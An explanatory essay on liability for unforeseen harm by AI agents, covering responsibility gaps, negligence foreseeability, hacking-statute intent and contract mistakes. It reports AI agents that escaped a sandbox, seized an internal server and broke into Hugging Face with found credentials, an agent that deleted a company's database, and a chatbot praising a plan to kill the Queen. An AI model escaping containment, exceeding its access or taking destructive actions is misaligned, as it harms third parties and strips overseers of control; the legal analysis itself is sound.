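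His point about incentives is sound in principle, but it assumes outsiders can tell who was careful. When a model is opaque and several companies helped build it, a careless company can pass off its failure as a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that engineers have established standards of care for bridges and buildings, but people still dispute how to set them for AI. Until someone settles that, a claim that everyone took reasonable care is hard to confirm or refute.

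Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace the harm to a human, that person is responsible, and if we cannot, no one is a fitting target for blame and it is a mistake to demand one. On this view, existing ways of answering for harm are enough. The second half of the argument is partly a dispute about words, since a harm with no fitting target for blame is what Matthias calls a gap. But Tigard is right that wanting to blame someone does not show that anyone deserves it.

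Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome in tragic choices, where every option violates a serious obligation, as when doctors have too few ventilators for their patients. Whoever decides will feel guilty and may be blamed unfairly. A machine could make the choice without distress, but people benefit fully only if they accept that nobody bears the usual responsibility for the outcome. Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. The argument would not excuse the maker of the robot pet, because letting a toy gallop near a child is not a tragic choice.

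### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that these disputes conflate four kinds of responsibility. In a *culpability* gap, the kind that concerned Matthias, nobody deserves blame. In a *moral accountability* gap, people cannot explain their own actions to others, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system found cancer. A *public accountability* gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, for instance because a private company's software made it. In an *active responsibility* gap, the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

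*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also argues that the usual concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

Active responsibility matters most when a developer claims not to have expected what an agent did. That claim can be a good answer to blame, but only if the developer had first done their duty to look for trouble. If designers never thought that looking was their job, their surprise results from this gap in active responsibility and does not excuse it.

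### When many people each did a little

The hardest cases for tracing involve many contributors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car with a human driver, an automated driving system from the manufacturer, software from two other companies, data from other drivers, and several agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Each contributor may have a legitimate excuse for a crash. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, which predates AI and also arises in large bureaucracies and corporations.

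Serious harm can arise even if nobody does anything unreasonable. Suppose that 50 people each make a decision that adds an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, which is acceptable on its own. The chance that the finished product does serious harm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Nobody would have approved that total risk, but none of the decisions required anyone to approve it.

Knowledge and control can also belong to different people. At OpenAI, the staff who knew about the message board were not the ones who restarted the tests.

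Kiener (2025) thinks that many people are responsible for the harm in such cases, so there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. That fits the OpenAI case better than it fits the 50 small decisions, where it is hard to say what any one person did wrong. Blaming the group as a whole is also difficult. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a 2022 paper objects that an AI system's developers are connected only by their involvement with a machine, and that they join, leave and change roles.

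Armies have a partial solution in the chain of command. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that it already distributes responsibility between levels and could do so for autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This guarantees that someone will be held responsible, but accepting blame does not make a person deserve it, and organisations might choose a convenient scapegoat.

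Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would instead design organisations so that, for each relevant action a system takes, at least one person understands the system's limits and knows that they may have to answer for the action. In the example of the 50 decisions, that person's job would include adding up the risks. They would also need the power to stop the release, or the organisation would again have separated knowledge of the risks from control over them.

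### Blame and the duty to compensate

Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody may still owe the victim money. Königs distinguishes blame from what he calls moral liability for damages, a moral duty to compensate a person for harm one has caused, whether or not the law requires it. For example, an engineer who recklessly tests a driverless car on a busy street and happens to hit nobody deserves blame but has no one to compensate. The maker of the robot pet may have taken every reasonable precaution and deserve no blame, but it chose to sell the robot and made money from it, while the child did neither. That is a good moral reason for the company to pay the medical bills instead of the family, although whether the law should make it pay is a separate question.

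Compensation can come from sources other than the company. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society already spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. Danaher suggests social insurance funds for unexpected harm from choices that people have delegated to machines. Such a fund could pay the child's family without waiting for anyone to trace the gallop to a decision.

Paying compensation does not remove the reasons for blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that a rich company may hardly notice the cost, and that public criticism sometimes does more to change its behaviour. A family that has been fully compensated can still fairly ask why nobody limited the robot's speed.

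## Does negligence law excuse harm that no one foresaw?

The maker of Matthias's robot pet may avoid liability for negligence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the gallop, even if the injured child's family has a good moral claim against it. American courts may consider foreseeability when they decide whether the maker owed the child a duty of care, whether it breached this duty by being careless, and whether its carelessness was connected closely enough to the injury to justify liability (proximate cause). The maker needs to succeed on only one of these questions to defeat the negligence claim.

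In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer who later became a judge, argued that courts would often be unable to find a person responsible for harm caused by software agents. He imagined Alef, a program that runs air traffic control and draws on many other programs. If one of Alef's decisions leads to a crash, there may be nobody who chose that decision or could have expected it. Courts normally look for someone who could have foreseen the accident, but Karnow thought they would find no one, because such programs are useful precisely when they do things their designers did not plan. He proposed a registry that would certify agents for a fee and compensate victims without determining who was at fault.

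*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a later version of the argument, which Yavar Bathaee made in 2018. Bathaee asked how a court can expect a reasonable person to foresee what a system will do if the people who built it cannot. This reasoning is strongest if a defendant must be able to foresee the agent's particular decision, but courts have usually required less.

### Duty, breach and proximate cause

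A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority of New York's highest court, held that the railway owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe a duty of care to everyone and that foreseeability matters only when a jury considers proximate cause.

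American courts still disagree about whether foreseeability belongs in the question of duty. Most states treat it as part of duty, according to Abungu, and many of them examine the details of the particular injury. Others, including Arizona and Wisconsin, have removed it from duty, as has the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Steenson (2023) explains that the aim is to leave policy to the judge and foreseeability to the jury. Iowa's courts adopted this approach in *Thompson* (Sloven, 2015). The difference matters to an injured person because a case that fails on duty ends before any jury hears how the developer tested its agent.

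At the breach stage, the jury decides whether the defendant was careless by weighing the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, stresses that a defendant can be careless without having foreseen the risk, as long as a reasonable person would have foreseen it. The Restatement's official comments add that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is. This is probably the most important part of the doctrine for a developer surprised by an agent, because failing to investigate the risk can itself be careless.

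Whether someone breached their duty of care doesn't depend on what harm resulted. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed people to the same dangers.

A claim can still fail at proximate cause if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events, or if the victim was outside the group of people at risk. A developer will usually prefer to argue about the chain of events, since agents often reach harmful results in strange ways. Whether that argument works depends on how generally the court describes the harm.

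### An oil spill, a lamp and a vat of cyanide

In 1951 engineers on a ship called the *Wagon Mound* carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf and caught fire. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. Under an English rule from 1921, that would not have mattered, because a careless defendant had to pay for all the direct consequences of the carelessness.

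In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council, then a final court of appeal for Australia, rejected the rule. It held that a careless defendant is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also fouled the wharf's slipways, but this did not make the defendant liable for a fire that nobody could have foreseen.

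In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords showed how broad a "kind" of damage can be. Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went in to explore. A lamp fell into the hole and broke, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded. The younger boy suffered severe burns.

The Scottish courts had rejected the boy's claim because experts agreed that nobody would have expected an explosion. The House of Lords allowed it, since anyone could foresee a child burning himself on a lamp. Lord Reid held that it was no defence that "a known source of danger" had caused harm in an unpredictable way.

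Nine months later, the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A workman accidentally knocked an asbestos cement cover into a vat of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, but a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned Doughty, who had come to deliver a message. Factories had used such covers for more than 20 years. Only experiments after the accident revealed that great heat makes the material produce water, which turns to steam and throws out the liquid. Doughty's lawyer argued that a splash was foreseeable and that the eruption was only a bigger splash. The judges rejected this argument, and Doughty lost the £150 he had won at trial.

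The two decisions are easier to reconcile by looking at what people knew about the source of the danger than by looking at the injuries, since both victims suffered burns and some sort of burn was foreseeable in each case. Everyone knew that a lit lamp could burn a child, but nobody knew that the cover could make the vat erupt. A model trained on insecure code in 2024, before anyone had reported emergent misalignment, was like the cover. An agent that people have deliberately made good at breaking into computers is much more like the lamp.

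Under section 29 of the Restatement, which Garmisa (2021) quotes, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. Zipursky gives the standard example of a father who hands his daughter a loaded gun, which she drops on someone's foot. Giving her the gun was careless because she might fire it, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable for the injury. Anyone could foresee a child dropping a gun, so the test can excuse a careless defendant even when the harm was foreseeable.

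### One attack, two descriptions

Suppose a company trains an agent to find and exploit security flaws, and the agent escapes from its sandbox through a flaw nobody knew about and breaks into a stranger's server. Lawyers for the two sides will describe the event differently, but both accurately. The company's lawyers will say that an agent exploited an unknown flaw, which makes the case look like *Doughty*, while the stranger's lawyers will say that an agent trained to break into systems broke into one, which makes it look like *Hughes*.

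Section 29 helps to choose between them because it focuses on what the company did wrong. If the stranger complains only that the company failed to repair the flaw, the claim fails, since nobody can repair an unknown flaw. But the stranger might instead complain that the company relied on a single barrier between a hacking agent and the internet. That would be careless because the agent might find some way through and attack someone. The break-in is the kind of harm that made relying on one barrier careless, and the particular flaw is only a detail of how it happened.

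A description of the risk can also be too general. If the risk is that "AI may do something harmful and unexpected", every AI accident is foreseeable. Lord Justice Diplock objected to similar reasoning in *Doughty*. The trial judge had held that because some substances explode in molten cyanide, the factory had to keep out any substance that would explode, whether or not it could have known of the danger. Diplock replied that the factory would then be using its furnace at its own peril, which amounts to strict liability.

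A sensible middle course is to ask whether a careful person could have used the description to choose a precaution. For example, a careful person who knew that "the agent may attack systems outside the test" would have a reason to cut its connection to the internet. Apart from perhaps not building the agent, no particular precaution follows from a description as general as "the agent may surprise us".

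Several scholars favour describing the harm in fairly general terms. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Maarten Herbosch similarly thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. But other researchers warn that it is unclear how courts will decide, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same accident.

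### Stopping a test after a warning

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for weighing risks against precautions. A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

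Suppose that pausing a test for a week would cost a developer $2 million and remove all risk of a break-in at another company that week. A break-in would cause a loss of $50 million. The developer should pause the test if the chance of a break-in is above 4%, because 4% of $50 million is $2 million.

| Situation | Chance of a break-in that week | *P* × *L* | Careless not to pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
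| Before any warning | 0.01% | $5,000 | No |
| After agents take over an internal server | 10% | $5 million | Yes |
| After the takeover, with that server cut off from the internet | 1% | $500,000 | No |

If cutting off the server costs $100,000 and lowers the expected loss by $4.5 million, leaving it connected would plainly be careless. Once the developer has cut it off, pausing the test as well would cost more than it saves. A developer who has been warned may therefore have a duty to take some precautions but not to stop the test.

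The developer also can't lower *P* by keeping its managers uninformed. *P* is the likelihood of harm that a reasonable developer would have recognised, and a reasonable developer would make sure that the people restarting a test knew what had happened in the last one.

Nobody knows *P* for an event that has never happened, and each side's experts will choose a figure that helps their case. This matters less when the precaution costs almost nothing, as a second lawsuit over the Sydney fire showed. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, the owners of ships that had burned at the wharf sued the same defendant. This time the evidence suggested that the engineer on the defendant's ship should have recognised a small risk of fire. The Privy Council held the defendant liable because the risk was real and preventing the spill would have cost nothing.

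In the first case, the owners of the wharf had a good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own workers had been welding nearby, so the defendant could have replied that the owners should have foreseen it too. The courts therefore treated the same fire as unforeseeable in that case and foreseeable in the second, partly because the claimants had different interests in what to prove. A ruling that some AI behaviour was unforeseeable might deserve caution for the same reason.

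Some scholars think weighing costs in this way is too lenient when people may get hurt. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that tort law should require people to prevent physical harm as far as reasonably possible, even where a strict cost-benefit comparison would require less.

### When a surprise becomes common knowledge

Doughty's employer escaped liability because nobody knew what the cover could do. A factory that knew the results of the later experiments could not have used that defence. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents. It argues that deployers know, or ought to know, that agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions without permission, because published incidents have shown them doing so. Since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, the paper treats an agent's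 unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk and therefore not as an excuse.

They conclude that no responsible director could deploy such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. They also propose a system of registration and automated controls that would provide these measures, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Still, the argument about foreseeability is sound for harms that resemble the reported ones. Reports of agents deleting databases put deployers on notice that agents may delete data, but not that they may cause a new kind of harm. The reports also don't show that a particular precaution was worth its cost.

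What a defendant ought to know also depends on who the defendant is. A developer's engineers should have read the incident reports. A bakery that uses an agent to order flour may know only what the agent's seller told it, so a seller who plays down the risk may bear more of the blame.

### Abungu's proposal

Abungu wants to make it easier for injured people to sue developers, and starts from the idea that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. Engineers routinely define a device by its inputs and outputs and leave out everything else. The design of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water, beans and coffee, but not where the water comes from. Abungu calls these decisions abstraction choices. Developers make them when they use a huge neural network, choosing accuracy over a system people can understand, or when they train by reward, setting a goal instead of specifying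 each action. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability they engineered.

His proposal covers personal injuries caused by highly autonomous agents, when the victim sues the developer in the United States. It has three parts:

1. Courts should keep the existing rules wherever these already let such claims proceed.
2. When judges decide on duty, they should treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable, without examining how it happened.
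3. Juries should still examine the details when they decide on breach and proximate cause.

Abungu imagines a hospital where an agent that schedules operations wrongly gives a heart patient low priority, and the patient dies. In a state where judges examine the details of the case when deciding whether the developer owed a duty of care, the developer could argue that the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. The judge might dismiss the case. Under Abungu's rule, the patient's family would reach a jury, but the developer could still win by showing that it had designed and tested the agent with reasonable care.

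One objection to Abungu's rule is that it would discourage useful innovation. He replies that it affects few cases and that careful developers keep their defences. Keating and Dilan Esper raise a more serious objection. They argue that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, since nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that his rule only moves the question of foreseeability to a later stage, and that it may also encourage developers to use more transparent models.

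Critics could also deny that opacity is a choice. Abungu suggests simpler alternatives, such as decision trees and small neural networks, but admits that they are less accurate and harder to scale. Nobody could build a modern general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so developers can only choose whether to build and release such an agent at all. That choice still supports his conclusion about duty, for the same reason that the maker of the robot pet is accountable for selling it.

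The proposal's main weakness is that it leaves proximate cause unchanged. Abungu thinks juries already treat both sides fairly on that issue, but he notes that a claim can fail because the harm came about through an unexpected chain of events. A developer that can no longer persuade a judge with this argument will make it to the jury instead. Weil's proposal addresses this problem more directly.

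Others doubt that any version of negligence law would work for such harm. Mukherjee and Chang argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and they would replace the search for causes with strict liability or no-fault schemes. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better than the alternatives because it is flexible and gives more weight to the benefits of risky activities. The July 2026 attack gives Ramakrishnan's view some support, because OpenAI's records made it possible to trace much of what the agents did and what staff knew. That might not be possible at a small company with poor records.

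### Answering for an agent as if it were an employee

An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, even if it chose and supervised the employee well and did not foresee the mistake. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue for a similar principle for AI in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They say that AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so courts should judge the programs' behaviour by objective standards and hold the people and companies using them responsible for the result. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care.

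This would make surprise a much weaker excuse. If a human bookkeeper deleted a client's accounts without checking for a copy, the firm would have to pay, even if it had not expected the deletion. A firm that used an AI bookkeeper would have to pay for the same mistake.

But Ayres and Balkin do not apply the comparison consistently. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare it to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. The designer is then liable if it failed to take reasonable care, for example in choosing training data, filtering outputs and testing. This choice of comparison matters as much as the choice between *Hughes* and *Doughty*. A careful journalist would never print an invented conviction, so the journalist comparison would make liability almost automatic. Under the design comparison, the designer can still argue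 that no reasonable safeguard would have prevented the error.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has barred one version of this excuse by statute. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316), which the governor approved in October 2025, added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that AI harmed them, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

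The section preserves every other defence and expressly allows evidence about causation, about foreseeability, and that someone else was partly at fault. In California, the designers in Calo's garage story could not argue in their defence that the car had acted on its own, but they could still try to show that no reasonable engineer would have expected it to run its engine overnight.

AB 316 therefore does not make anyone liable for unforeseeable harm, and a claimant must still prove every part of negligence. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It may be narrower in practice than it sounds, since Heckman and Wobbrock reported in 1999 that such defences had not succeeded. Its main use may be to stop defendants from confusing a jury by blaming the software.

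Judges will sometimes have trouble separating the banned argument from the permitted ones. A developer who argues that nobody could have foreseen an agent's behaviour will naturally say that the agent came up with it on its own. Courts should admit that explanation as evidence of what people could have known, but not as a reason to blame the agent instead of the developer.

Courts have had less than a year to interpret the section. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety. OpenAI could dispute whether AB 316 applies, because the section refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the plaintiff is the state.

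### The July attack and a deleted database

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, a duty of care might be the hardest part to prove. Courts are often reluctant to recognise a duty to protect others from purely financial loss, and the parties could dispute whether a break-in counts as damage to property. Abungu's proposal would not help Hugging Face, because it covers only personal injury.

The argument that OpenAI breached its duty of care is weaker for May than for July, when it resumed testing after its staff had seen agents take control of Artifactory. OpenAI repaired the known flaw, but a jury could well find that this precaution was not enough.

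On proximate cause, OpenAI would emphasise the strangest facts: hundreds of agents cooperated, some gave up their own chance of success, and many were looking for information about a check that did not exist. These facts mostly concern how and why the attack happened. Restarting the tests was careless because agents trying to break into software might break into someone else's, so *Hughes* is a closer match than *Doughty*. OpenAI might have a better argument about shared fault. The agents used Hugging Face login details they had found in a public dataset, and if Hugging Face was partly to blame for this, a court could award it less in damages.

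In the PocketOS case, an agent deleted the database of the company using it. The company's claim against a supplier would depend heavily on their contract, and a court might reduce its damages if it had given the agent too much access or kept no separate copy of the data.

The division of fault is clearer when the victim is neither the agent's user nor its developer. Suppose an accounting firm's agent deletes a customer's records, causing a loss of $100,000. The firm gave the agent permission to delete files that it only needed to read. The developer knew the agent sometimes deleted files without asking, but did not warn the firm. The customer ignored advice to keep copies. A jury might put 60% of the fault on the firm, 30% on the developer and 10% on the customer. In a state that divides damages by fault, the customer would then recover $90,000.

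Under AB 316, neither the firm nor the developer could blame the agent, but each could blame the other. The firm would say it could not have known about the agent's habit. The developer would say the agent could not have deleted anything if the firm had given it read-only access.

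## What happens when the law asks what someone knew or intended?

A company can lose a negligence case over a danger it didn't know about, but most serious crimes and some rules about mistakes in contracts depend on what somebody actually knew or intended. These rules are hard to apply to an agent's unexpected behaviour, because the people who ran the agent may have known nothing about that behaviour, and in law the agent has no mind.

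Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. Suppose a man throws a brick off a roof and hits a pedestrian. He acted intentionally if he was aiming at her, and knowingly if he was practically certain of hitting her. He was reckless if he realised he might hit someone and threw the brick anyway, and negligent if he never thought about pedestrians but should have. If he says he did not expect to hit her, that is a good defence to a charge that he intended to and a weak defence to a charge of recklessness, but it does not answer a charge of negligence.

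If a crime requires a state of mind that no human involved had, the agent cannot supply it. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise", and police later caught Chail in royal grounds with a crossbow. In English law, a person can become an accomplice by saying only a few words, if they intend to encourage the crime. A human friend who had sent Chail those messages could well have been guilty, but a chatbot cannot have the necessary intention, and no human wrote the messages.

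### The American hacking statute

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. These are the offences most relevant to a break-in.

| Offence | Forbidden conduct | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it allows, and obtaining information | Intent to access |
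| Computer fraud | Unauthorised access that furthers a fraud and obtains something of value | Knowledge of the access and intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowledge of the sending and intent to damage |
| Reckless damage | Unauthorised access that causes damage | Intent to access and recklessness about the damage |
| Damage and loss | Unauthorised access that causes damage and loss | Intent to access |

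The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits much of the middle column. The agents used other people's login details, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines and copied private code. But no evidence has emerged that anyone at OpenAI meant them to enter Hugging Face's systems, and staff did not trace the attack to OpenAI's agents until a week after it ended. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, as saying he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

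Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the attack, they would read like a confession. He is right, but the replacement also changes the law that applies. American courts can hold a company guilty of a crime that an employee commits at work, partly for the company's benefit, because they attribute the employee's intent to the company. When an agent breaks in, courts have no employee's intent to attribute.

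The law firm Ballard Spahr suggests that the offence of reckless damage could avoid this problem. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a company may be reckless if it switches off a hacking model's safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. That may well be reckless, but recklessness in this offence concerns only the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access. The same problem would affect a CFAA lawsuit by Hugging Face, since the statute lets victims sue only over a violation. The statute also rules out suits for negligent software design.

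Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim ignorance, and that later ones must know what their agents can do. This is a strong argument that later companies are reckless, but a weaker one that they know or intend the result. A company that has seen agents escape knows they may do it again, just as the man on the roof knows he may hit someone. But unless it knows that a particular test will lead to a break-in, it has taken a risk without necessarily choosing the result.

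American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed a fact was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff failed to pass warnings to the people who restarted the tests. On the public evidence, this looks more like poor communication than a plan to keep managers ignorant, but internal messages could change that assessment.

In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer, draws a comparison with a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone. That is a sensible view of responsibility, but the CFAA would require intent, and leaving the cage unlocked does not show that the owner intended the attack.

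### A worm that spread too fast

Courts have already applied the statute to a program that surprised its author. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the early internet. He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, so before copying itself it checked whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their machines falsely answer yes, so Morris made it copy itself anyway one in every seven times it got that answer.

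He badly underestimated how often the worm would try the same machines. A computer that answered yes 70 times would still receive about ten extra copies. The copies piled up, and computers at universities and military sites crashed or stopped responding.

In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected Morris's argument that the government had to prove he meant to cause damage. Under the statute as it then stood, the government had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

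Cohen and colleagues cite the Morris case as support for CFAA liability when a program does harm without further instructions. The case shows that not having expected so much damage can fail as a defence. But Morris wrote his worm to enter other people's computers, and OpenAI seems to have had no such intention. If he had confined the worm to his own machines and it had escaped through a fault he did not know about, the case would be a better guide to the July attack.

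Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a judge let a customer's CFAA claim proceed after a remote software update unintentionally damaged a car. Porsche had sent the update on purpose, so this case too involved deliberate access. Neither decision helps much when the access itself was unexpected.

### Britain and Switzerland

A person commits an offence under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 if they make a computer do something, intending to get access to a program or data, and know that the access is unauthorised. They need not have a particular computer in mind. A person who told an agent to break into whatever it could find would therefore be guilty even if they could not predict its targets. OpenAI had instead told its agents to attack only the test programs.

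Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) identifies a possible gap in the Act, which may not cover someone who carelessly or recklessly releases a system that attacks others. Section 3 makes it an offence to impair a computer recklessly, but only if the defendant also knew that their act was unauthorised. The American statute has a similar gap.

Swiss criminal law defines intention more broadly. A person acts intentionally if they think a result is possible and accept it. This could matter a great deal for agents, as a 2014 art project showed. The art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik wrote a program called the Random Darknet Shopper and gave it $100 in bitcoin a week. Each week it bought a random item from Agora, an online black market, and had it posted to a gallery in St Gallen. The purchases included cigarettes, fake designer jeans, a scan of a Hungarian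 passport and ten ecstasy pills.

The artists did not know the program would buy ecstasy, but they had sent it to a market full of drugs, knew it might buy some and displayed the pills when they arrived. One of them, Domagoj Smoljo, said they were responsible for everything the program did because they had run the code. In January 2015 the public prosecutor seized the exhibits. A few months later the prosecutor returned everything except the pills and dropped the case, accepting that the public debate raised by the work justified showing the drugs.

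The decision therefore did not establish that a program's owner escapes liability for its purchases. The prosecutor excused the artists because of the work's public value, and someone who used the same program to buy things for personal use could not count on the same excuse.

Under the Swiss approach, it would be enough for a prosecutor in a case like OpenAI's to prove that somebody recognised and accepted the possibility of an outside break-in, even if nobody wanted one. OpenAI could answer that it rebuilt the sandbox because it did not accept that possibility. A developer that knew its repairs were inadequate and started the test anyway would find this much harder to argue.

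### Lawsuits without criminal charges

No criminal charges against OpenAI or Anthropic had been publicly reported by early December 2026. An executive order in June had directed the US attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but it did not change what prosecutors must prove.

Two civil suits have followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission, or caused such access. Knowledge is harder to establish than causation, because OpenAI plainly ran the agents. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI already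 knew its agents were out of control.

LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. But LASST must still prove knowledge, because AB 316 only removes one of OpenAI's defences. LASST may also have to explain why it can sue over an attack on someone else's computers, since the right to sue under the computer crime law belongs to the computers' owner or lessee. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

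The owner may not want to sue. Klonick (2026) reports in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that Hugging Face's chief executive publicly thanked OpenAI's team after the disclosure. Klonick, a law professor, thinks the real failure was OpenAI's poor containment, and that the company left a third party exposed to harm with "no clear liability".

California's attorney general chose claims that largely avoid the question of intent. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards, and describes the attack as "entirely foreseeable". The state doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted Hugging Face's data, but it must persuade a court that public nuisance law, which is associated with problems such as blocked roads and foul air, also covers risky software tests.

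*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order, the profits from the alleged conduct and fines of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI reportedly told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The fines would total $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but could reach $2.5 billion if it counted misleading statements to a million users separately. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company faces.

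### Ether at 250 times the market price

Contract law usually depends on what the parties appeared to agree, not on what they privately thought. Knowledge matters when one side has made a serious mistake and the other side knows it. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to apply this rule to two computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a company that traded on it by computer. In April 2017 a series of ordinary faults and precautions led to some very unusual trades.

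1. Quoine changed some of its systems but forgot to update the program that normally posted many of the exchange's orders for ether, a cryptocurrency. The program stopped posting them.
2. With few orders left, Quoine's software calculated that some customers who had traded with borrowed money could no longer cover their loans. It began buying ether for them at the best price available.
3. B2C2's program also lacked market data, so it fell back on an emergency price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.
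4. The programs traded with each other. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the market price would have brought it about 12.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms made completed trades irreversible. Quoine replied that its customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly pay such a price.

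Nobody at either company knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority of the court looked at what the programmer knew and intended. It did this because programs of this type always give the same output for the same input. A court should ask whether, between writing the program and the trade, the programmer knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that mistake. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had chosen the emergency price to protect B2C2 when data ran short, and the court was not persuaded that he was trying to take advantage of anyone's mistake.

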